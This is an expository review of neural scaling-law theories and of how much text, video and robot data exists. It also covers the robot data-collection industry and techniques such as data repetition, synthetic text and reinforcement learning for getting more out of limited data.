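where f_k is the frequency of item k. Each term is the chance that item k comes up in the test after never appearing in training. If all items are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the error does too.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces items with skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact. In this theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it, needs some minimum number of examples to acquire it, and acquires the most frequently used skills first. If the frequency of the k-th most frequently used skill falls as 1/k^(α+1), loss falls as a power law, with exponent α for model size and α/(α+1) for the amount of data.

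Rare skills take a lot of data to learn. Suppose a household robot needs 100 examples of each skill, and its k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k².

| Skills learned | Random recordings needed | Situations needing a skill it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.6 million | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 160 million | 0.06% |

Each tenfold cut in failures takes a hundred times as many recordings. Nearly all of the last 160 million show the robot things it can already do, and collecting them is expensive because it means waiting for rare cases, such as a dropped jar or, for a car, an unusual event on the road. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) makes the more general claim that practice in a uniform environment produces an exponential curve, while a heavy tail of rare situations produces a power law.

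The tail can also run out of new cases. In Hutter's check on about 20,000 words from one book, the error followed a reasonable power law at first, but with more data it fell faster than the fitted curve because the book contains a limited number of different words. Error might also fall faster than a power law for a robot in a closed warehouse, though probably not for one that works in strangers' homes.

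Michaud and colleagues built an artificial test with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the sudden drops in loss on individual subtasks averaged out to a smooth power law. This may explain how loss can fall smoothly while new abilities appear abruptly. But even on this artificial test, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.29 for training time, while the measured exponent was 0.45.

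The evidence from real language models is thin. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that a small model seemed to predict by the same method. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with an expected 1.08, but their method had an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so either most tokens depend on many skills or the skills are not all-or-nothing. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation.

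The refitted text formula also conflicts with the theory. Given the formula's exponent of 0.35 for model size, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37, so error falls faster with more data than the theory predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The order of learning may also depend on more than frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work in which a model has to learn simple skills before the ones built from them. For example, a robot can hardly learn to pour before it can grasp, even if it has seen many videos of pouring.

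### Choosing examples instead of collecting more

If the hypothetical robot could have exactly 100 examples of each of its first 1,000 skills, it would need 100,000 recordings instead of 160 million. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) works out when such savings are possible.

A very simple classifier that learns a dividing line between two categories illustrates why error falls more slowly as data grows. Examples far from the line are easy and add almost nothing, while examples close to it help locate it precisely. As the model improves, fewer of the examples collected at random are informative, so additional data reduces the error less. A developer who ranks the examples perfectly by difficulty and keeps only the hardest can make the error fall exponentially with the number kept.

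Error falls faster than the old power law only if the developer discards a larger share as the pool grows, because keeping any fixed share brings the power law back. When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, since the model has not yet learned the basics. The ranking also has to be very good. If the ranking model's dividing line is tilted just 10 degrees from the true one, discarding more than about three quarters of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is a little over half.

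Sorscher and colleagues then found better-than-power-law curves for real image classifiers, but at larger scale they could discard only a modest share of the data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, the best methods could drop about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Most existing ranking methods performed poorly on ImageNet, and all of them worsened the imbalance between categories. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example separately generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, the range where the gains should be largest.

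ImageNet may be an unfair test, since its makers had already filtered out many uninformative pictures. Raw footage from a street camera is far more repetitive, so a developer could probably discard much more of it. But selection mainly saves training compute, because someone still has to record the large pool before picking the best examples. The robot's makers would also save on collection only if they knew which situations were missing from its data and staged them.

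### Exponents from language and from the model itself

Until recently, no theory could predict an exponent for real text without fitting something to the curve first. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did so from two measurements of the text:

- γ describes how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text.
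- β describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows.

Distant tokens are only weakly correlated, and a small dataset is too noisy to reveal these correlations. The noise shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tokens, so more text lets the model use words further back. Combining the two measurements gives a data exponent of γ/(2β). The exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both values agreed with the curves of models trained from scratch.

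At these rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times the data for the simple stories and about 136 times for Wikipedia, which fits the idea that loss falls more slowly on richer data. However, the margins of error on the two exponents nearly overlap, and the models in these tests used only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models use many thousands. Cagnetta and colleagues tested only text, though researchers could look for similar statistics in video or robot logs.

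Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that loss can fall as a power law even when the data contains no power laws. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. No point was much more common than the others, and there was no long tail of rare skills. A power law in loss is therefore weak evidence for the skills account or any other explanation. When they replaced real text with simpler and simpler imitations, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

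One possible reason is how models store what they know. A language model represents each token with a list of a few thousand numbers but has to keep track of far more features than that. The features therefore share space, which is called superposition, and this causes some interference between them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) showed in a small artificial model that this interference is inversely proportional to the length of the list, almost regardless of how common each feature is. In four families of openly available language models, the exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This result covers scaling with model size but not with data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the measurements cover the model's output layer and don't establish what causes the scaling in the rest of the network.

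*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) extends the idea to data. As a language model becomes confident in its predictions, the step that converts its scores into probabilities passes back a weaker training signal. Liu and Gore calculate that this alone makes the loss fall with an exponent of one third, whatever the text. Published fits to the Chinchilla experiments give exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of that value. If the calculation is right, changing the data would alter only the starting height of the curve, and halving the reducible loss would always take eight times as much data. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis and suggest that the lower exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues may apply early in training and their own later on.

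### What the theories imply for recordings of the physical world

If the data-based theories are right, developers have to measure a new scaling curve for a video or robot model. The best evidence is that Hestness and colleagues found different rates for words, translation, images and speech. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) adds a rate for models of molecules, a data exponent of about 0.54, which means that halving the reducible loss takes less than four times the data. Liu and Gore's argument might not apply to robots, because it depends on a model choosing among a fixed set of tokens, and many robot policies output continuous movements.

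The theories also differ on whether repeating data helps. In the skills account, the amount of distinct data caps what a model can learn, because a second pass over the same recordings adds no rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Ten thousand hours of the same motorway would be little better than a few hundred. Liu and Gore think that, once a dataset is varied enough, further gains may come from more training steps on the same data. The image-selection experiments support the general point that redundant examples add little. The claim that rare cases account for most of the error has clear support only in artificial tasks, where researchers set the frequencies themselves.

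All of these theories predict a model's error on the kind of data it trained on. None predicts whether training on video would improve its reasoning about anything else, but the skills account suggests how it could. Text seldom describes what happens to a full glass on a tilting tray, while video often shows events like this. If a model used the same internal skill for both text and video, adding video would make a rare skill common in the training data, and the model would learn it much sooner. Video would not improve the model's handling of text if it learned separate skills for each.

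## How much text, video and robot data exists

A scaling curve is only useful to a developer who can get the data. There are a few hundred trillion tokens of usable public text, and the largest known training sets are already more than a tenth of that size. Online video is plentiful, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much text it is equivalent to. Recordings of robots at work are scarce, and a new industry pays people to make more.

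### The estimate for text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people. They first inferred the number of pages in Google's index from searches for 100 test words. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They then multiplied the number of pages by the average amount of text per page, and adjusted the result for poor text and for training on the same text more than once.

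| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw text | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough for training | about 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeating it | about 3 times | 2 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

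Multiplying the central values for pages, bytes and tokens gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure of 510 trillion comes from a simulation that draws each input from its whole range. The 20% and the factor of three are midpoints of the published ranges, included to show how the team could get from 510 trillion to about 300 trillion.

The quality adjustment relies on two studies of filtered web pages. One got its best results by keeping about a tenth of the raw crawl. The other removed about 30% of the text, and models trained on the rest outperformed those trained on hand-picked collections. To account for repetition, Villalobos and colleagues used an earlier estimate that repeated passes can be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original dataset. They lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make.

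The 300 trillion therefore includes repeats. The distinct text behind it is only about 100 trillion tokens.

A second method estimates the amount of text from the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. The team estimates that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total over the years. That total is an upper limit because it includes private posts and messages.

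The top of the published range is ten times the bottom, and even that range may be too narrow. Google's programming interface reports about twice as many results for a word as its website does, so the choice between them can double the estimate. The team's earlier estimate is another reason for caution. In 2022 they put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it all by 2024. They raised the figure about thirtyfold after learning that filtered web pages work well and that models tolerate some repetition, though neither finding involved new text.

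### Is the forecast on course?

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand from the size of the largest training sets in 2024, around 10 trillion tokens, and a historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year. They averaged this trend with a second projection, in which the growth of computing power limits the growth of data. The combined forecast gave an 80% chance that training sets would match the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Training smaller models on extra text, a common practice, brings the date forward to 2027 in a moderate case and 2025 in an extreme one.

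Epoch AI keeps a list of known dataset sizes up to August 2025. More recently, the larger version of DeepSeek V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model that is particularly strong in Korean.

| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
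| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

Growth in training data has stalled among developers who publish their figures. Qwen3's training set, at 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, was 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's a year earlier. Growth at that rate would have led to 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, more than twice what DeepSeek used. Epoch AI's long-run growth rate of 3.7 times a year would have led to about 200 trillion. Epoch's list also includes a figure that would contradict this slowdown, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But Epoch lists only 23 trillion for the smaller sister model and doesn't explain the difference, so the larger figure is too doubtful to rely on.

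The companies with the strongest models now disclose less about how they train them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It gives only a rough figure, "tens of trillions of tokens", for leading models before disclosure became patchy. Developers who let anyone download their models also say little about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe.

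The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. If training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2028, close to the original median. If they stayed at around 33 trillion, that would not mean text is abundant, since developers might be leaving the remaining text unused because it is worse.

Stanford HAI also reports that leading AI researchers believe the field has already reached "peak data", meaning that it has used up the high-quality text. This can be consistent with the estimate, because a training set of 33 trillion tokens, if it contained few repeats, would be about a third of the distinct usable text, and developers presumably use the best text first.

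Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, which could delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on it would be a serious breach of privacy, and rival companies control different parts of it. Paying people to write more is not much better, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

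### How much video there is

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. That comes to 263 million hours a year, or just under a trillion seconds. Villalobos and colleagues assume ten years of uploads at this rate and count each second as 30 text tokens. They then scale up to the whole internet, taking YouTube's share of traffic as 7%.

The printed totals are 100 trillion tokens for YouTube and 1,350 trillion for all online video, but the stated assumptions give about 280 trillion and 4,100 trillion. The printed totals are consistent with 10 tokens per second instead of 30.

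The number of tokens assigned to each image affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The team chose 30 as a compromise between an estimate that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens of text and the hundreds of tokens that image-reading models often use for a single picture.

| Tokens per second of video | YouTube, ten years | All online video |
|---|---|---|
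| 3 | 28 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 10 | 95 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
| 30 | 280 trillion | 4,100 trillion |
| 300 | 2,800 trillion | 41,000 trillion |

The other assumptions are rough too. Uploads did not stay constant over ten years, and a site's share of traffic doesn't reliably indicate its share of the world's footage. Counting every second as a new image overstates the information in video, because one second of somebody talking to a camera looks much like the next. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that most of the useful information might be in the speech, which carries no more than about five tokens a second.

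They conclude that there is not enough existing video to prevent a shortage. The corrected figure weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. Even if all 4,100 trillion tokens were as useful as text, they would cover only about three more years of growth in demand at 2.4 times a year.

Factories made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them filmed continuously for a year, they would record about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Much of that footage would be useless, but there is clearly no shortage of cameras. The limits on new video are the cost of storing and sorting it, the need for permission from the people in it, and how much a model can learn from it.

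### Robot recordings in hours

Robot data has no equivalent of the web, because somebody must run a robot to make each recording. Levin (2025), in *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI*, estimates that DROID and Open X-Embodiment, two of the main open collections, total only about 5,000 hours. People upload that much video to YouTube every ten minutes.

Companies have more robot data. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that makes software for controlling robots, gathered about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post on robot learning. Levin's employer, the data company Scale AI, had collected more than 100,000 hours by September 2025, all of them that year, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. Scale's hours include demonstrations by people as well as robot trials.

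Robots already in commercial use can produce even more data. Ken Goldberg, co-founder of Ambi Robotics, reports that the company's warehouse robots collected 22 years of recordings in four calendar years. That is about 193,000 hours, from more than 100 million parcels, but all of it is of parcel sorting.

### The 100,000-year data gap

*Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares these collections with the data used to train chatbots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model that handles both. The largest set of recordings from remotely operated robots was about one year long. At that rate, Goldberg writes, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

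Llama 3's training text contains 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. Reading it day and night at 230 words a minute, a normal reading speed, would take about 100,000 years. At the same pace, GPT-3's training text would take about 2,000 years and DeepSeek V4-Pro's about 220,000.

Goldberg describes the calculation differently in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), where 100,000 years is the time needed to read the text on the internet, with no mention of images. Goldberg's figure of 35,000 years for all the video on YouTube is too low if the upload rate above is right, since YouTube would receive almost that much in a single year.

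A more basic objection is that reading time is a strange unit for measuring robot data. A reader takes in about five tokens a second, but a robot's cameras and joints produce far more numbers than that, most of them nearly identical to the ones before. If a second of robot data is worth 10 tokens, matching Llama 3's training data would take 48,000 years of recordings. If it is worth 300, it would take 1,600 years. Nobody has measured how many tokens a second of robot data is worth. Robots could also need even more data than language models, as Goldberg expects, because physical work is more complicated.

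*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long it would take to collect 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Meta's Llama 2. At 10 useful tokens per second, one robot would need about 6,300 years, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for downtime and useless footage. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for data from simulation, and by another 10 for data from videos of people, which gives 0.7 years.

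Dividing by the number of robots is sound as long as the robots do different things. The two factors of 10 have much weaker support, because they come from the proportions in which earlier experiments mixed their data. A mixture that worked in one experiment does not show that ten hours of human video can replace an hour on a robot. The post acknowledges that the benefits might not combine this way, particularly if the hard part is contact between the gripper and the object.

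Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that work well enough to sell, then collecting data as they work, instead of waiting 100,000 years for it. Ambi does this, so Goldberg has a commercial interest in the argument, but the parcel figures show that the approach can produce a lot of data cheaply. They don't show whether skills learned this way transfer to other jobs, or how the extra hours affect a robot's success rate.

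### The collection industry

Teleoperation produces data slowly. Goldberg says that workers in warehouses in China and the United States do it for a living, and that eight hours of work produces eight hours of data. Potter describes large "data collection factories" filled with people who do nothing else. Zhou reported in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (June 2026) that China's robot industry was mobilising large numbers of people to collect data.

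Filming people is cheaper than collecting data with robots. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes factory workers in Karur, a textile town in southern India, who wear cameras and smart glasses while they pack aprons. Objectways, a company in the town, sells such footage to AI developers. It also has staff who record themselves using hand-held robot claws, for example to screw the tops on and off dozens of different bottles, about 100 times over. One floor of its offices is a mock three-bedroom house where people chop onions and fold towels on camera.

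Objectways also pays Americans to film their housework, because homes differ in ways that affect a robot's work. Many Indian families eat from steel plates, which survive a hard grip or a fall. A robot trained only on steel plates would break the ceramic plates common in American kitchens.

Other companies recruit people online. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the San Francisco start-up Memories.ai pays people to film themselves preparing food, stocking shelves and repairing equipment, using a camera that weighs less than 45 grams. The company says it recorded more than a million hours in its first month and is aiming for more than 10 million by March 2027. Recording a million hours in a month would take about 5,700 people filming full time, or 33,000 filming for an hour a day. Memories.ai says its customers include three of the top five AI laboratories, but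 it won't name them. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, also pays people to record everyday tasks.

Rick Zhuang of Nvidia, which supplies software to Memories.ai, told Shao that human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation.

### What an hour costs, and who agreed to it

Reliable prices are hard to find, so the best available figures are indirect. Memories.ai has raised $16 million in total, so its first million hours cost at most $16 each on average, unless income from customers covered some of the cost. For robots, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a guess of about a billion dollars to run 1,000 of them for a year. That is $114 per robot-hour if they never stop, or over $1,000 per useful hour after the post's own allowance for waste.

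A woman whom NPR interviewed earns $90 a month packing aprons six days a week in the Karur factory, or roughly 40 cents an hour. When someone else already pays the worker, a recording might cost a data company little extra.

One worker had worn a camera three times before she learned from a reporter that the footage would train robots to do her job. Some workers in India sign up to record and are paid by the hour, but many others apparently have to wear the cameras without any explanation. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, calls this "exploitation of labor".

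Even when the wearer has agreed to the recording, other people in the picture may not have. Shao notes that the cameras can capture co-workers and passers-by. Filming in a mock house avoids this problem, but a mock house lacks much of the variety that makes real homes worth filming.

### How long 100,000 years would take

Goldberg's 100,000 years equal 877 million hours. At a million hours a month, Memories.ai would need 877 months, or 73 years, to record them. If it doubled its pace every six months, it would need only about 40 months. By then, nearly 600,000 people would be filming full time, which is a huge workforce for one company but about 0.1% of India's.

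This would still be video of people, which Goldberg does not count as robot data. Collecting the same number of hours by teleoperation within ten years would require about 42,000 robots, each with an operator working a normal week. At Scale's 2025 pace of 100,000 hours a year, collecting that many hours would take almost 9,000 years.

A total in hours also doesn't measure how varied the recordings are. Shawn Shen, the head of Memories.ai, told Shao that customers increasingly ask for a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles.

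## Experiments on getting more from limited data

Developers who run short of text can record the physical world, but they can also train on the same text several times, have models write new text, or have a model produce its own training data by attempting problems that a program can check. Each of these alternatives reduces the need for new recordings, at least for the abilities it improves.

### Repeating the same text

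Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how well repeated text substitutes for new text. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a collection of web text. In the main comparison, models of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens, but some used only new text while others repeated a smaller set several times. The largest model's loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

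To describe the effect of further passes, the team replaced the amount of data in the loss formula with an effective amount:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. The table gives the value of repetition under this formula.

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of new text |
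|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times the distinct text |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The formula overestimates how well models do after very long runs because it assumes that repetition never does harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. This happened to some of the team's own models, including ones trained for 44 passes. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the stock of text already includes a gain from repetition, so repeating text can't extend it much further.

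Muennighoff and colleagues also tried using Python code to make up for a shortage of text. Replacing up to half of the text with code did not lower the average score on 19 language tasks. Scores on two of the tasks, including a reasoning test called bAbI, rose sharply once the training data contained any code, possibly because code teaches a model to keep track of things that change. This is a small example of training on one kind of data helping with another, though code is much closer to prose than video is.

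Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well models can learn from a fixed amount of text, in this case 200 million tokens, when computing power is not a constraint. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling the parameters towards zero during training. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The team improved the results further by averaging the predictions of a group of separately trained models, called an ensemble.

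An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure, a 5.17-fold saving in data, is extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The saving stayed at about fivefold in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro's training set is about 20,000 times larger, and nobody knows whether the saving would hold at that scale.

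Training the ensemble also takes a lot of compute. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model here would have 10 million parameters. Each of the five models was 140 times that size, so the ensemble needed about 700 times the compute for every pass over the data. Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while text on the web grows 3%. At that rate, compute would grow 700-fold in less than five years. The finished model can still take little compute to run. A single small model trained on a mixture of the real text and text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

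Kim and colleagues also trained an existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model that used 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, which is probably too high. The run on 73 billion tokens used its original settings, and on the smaller dataset, reducing the batch size alone had raised the average by almost four points. A better-tuned run on all the data might well have beaten the ensemble.

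In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) made as many as 960 passes over 100 million tokens. To avoid training every member of an ensemble from scratch, they saved a copy of the model after every two passes and raised the learning rate in between so that the copies would differ. They trained most copies partly to imitate the previous one, and weighted each copy based on how much it helped with text kept out of training. The combined copies matched the loss of nanochat, an openly available training program, with about 12.9 times less data. An ordinary ensemble already achieved a factor of ten, and going from 256 passes to 960 raised the new method's factor only from 12 to 12.9. These factors aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures because the baselines differ.

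Other work from 2026 tries to keep a model from seeing exactly the same example twice. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hiding random parts of the input lowered the loss of models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even when training already used strong weight decay. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports that smaller batches and joining documents differently on each pass make more repetitions worthwhile. Methods like these might also get more out of a collection of robot recordings, but they wouldn't add rare events that the recordings lack.

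### Training on text that models write

A model can write far more text than people can, but training on its own output is risky. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that models can deteriorate over several generations when each one learns from text written by the one before it. They call this model collapse.

Collapse can begin even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a perfect model of those documents writes 10,000 new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mentions the disease. If none does, and the next model trains only on them, neither it nor any later model will write about the disease. Rare subjects disappear this way while common ones survive, until the text is nearly uniform. Real models also make errors,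 which speed this up. If rare cases account for much of a model's remaining error, as some theories of scaling suggest, collapse removes the examples that would help the model most.

In the main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then had it generate a replacement for the whole set. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 34 after training on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When every generation also trained on a random tenth of the real articles, the models degraded only slightly.

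Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that keeping old data, as developers usually do, makes a big difference to whether training on generated text degrades models. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the earlier ones, the loss rose with each generation. When they added the generated stories to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. More text alone doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse when trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate.

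The team proved why keeping the old data helps in a simple linear model. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times what it was after the first. If the data accumulates, generation i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the pool, and the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/i². The error is then at most 1.55 times the original after ten generations, and it never exceeds about 1.64 times. Accumulating data helped less with images than with text. Models that generated faces still got slowly worse, and their faces lost details such as glasses.

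*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested whether generated text improves training, rather than merely avoiding collapse. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of generated and ordinary text. With large datasets, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse. The ordinary pages came from an unfiltered web crawl, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad text. Developers who already filter their data would probably benefit less.

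Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, started from filtered educational pages and also counted the compute needed to rewrite them. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in the largest. The model from that largest run used a tenth of the training compute of the model that rewrote its data. It was slightly worse at predicting text on average but better on 10 of 16 kinds of text, so the rewriter's performance is not a strict upper limit.

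For mathematics and code, the best share of synthetic data rose to 100%. This is weaker evidence for synthetic data than it seems because, as Roberts and colleagues point out, the rewriter had itself trained on special collections of mathematics and code. Its output could pass on some of what it had learned from that human data, which the new model never saw directly.

Roberts and colleagues' other experiment ruled this out. They set aside 5 billion tokens, trained a rewriter on that text alone, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites. The new model beat the best result from the original text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. The rewrites added no new facts, so the gain must have come from getting more out of the existing ones. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of real text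 and another model's output did better than that other model. They suggest that learning from another model has some of the effect of an ensemble.

The studies disagree about whether larger models can use a greater share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less of it, whereas in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. One possible reason is that Kang and colleagues kept the dataset at 50 billion tokens as the models grew. For ordinary web text, all three studies found that the best share was about a third or less, so most of the training data still had to be real. Rewriting is also of little use for physical skills that people never put into words, because rephrasing the instructions for opening a jar does not add how hard to grip the lid.

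### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning can add information that was not in the training text, because something outside the model determines whether an attempt succeeded. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a version of this loop for mathematics:

1. A program gives the model a problem with a known answer.
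2. The model writes 16 attempts, choosing tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ.
3. A checker compares the final answers with the known one and gives each attempt a reward.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If success counts as 1 and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get +0.75 each and the others −0.25.
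5. Training makes the tokens in the above-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. The updated model then tries more problems.

The 53,000 problems in the main dataset can keep producing new training data without anyone writing out solutions, since the model writes different attempts each time. But if all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Pretraining still matters because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve this way.

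Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on graphics chips to measure how success rises with compute. The curve is S-shaped:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was close to 2 in some runs. At that value, doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share of the gain achieved from 50% to 80%, and doubling it again raises it to 94%. After that, more compute adds very little. In the longest run, which used 100,000 hours of compute, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

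The ceiling applies to one model and one way of training it. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning.

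Reinforcement learning probably accounts for a large part of the progress in mathematics and code since 2025, though the exact share is hard to know because companies are secretive. Better pretraining and longer reasoning also contributed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, became much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning that used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

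The exact share matters less to the question of real-world data than where the rewards came from. Khatri and colleagues' models improved by solving written problems, and this training used no recordings of the physical world. Current models also train on images, which might contribute to their mathematical ability, but these experiments give no sign that the models needed more sensory data to improve. This counts against any version of the transfer claim in which better reasoning requires more video.

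### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, think most of AI's future data should come from this kind of interaction. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve them in mathematics, coding and science. They also argue that imitating people can't produce a theorem no person has found, and that any fixed method of generating data will stop being useful once the model outgrows it, so the data has to get harder as the model improves.

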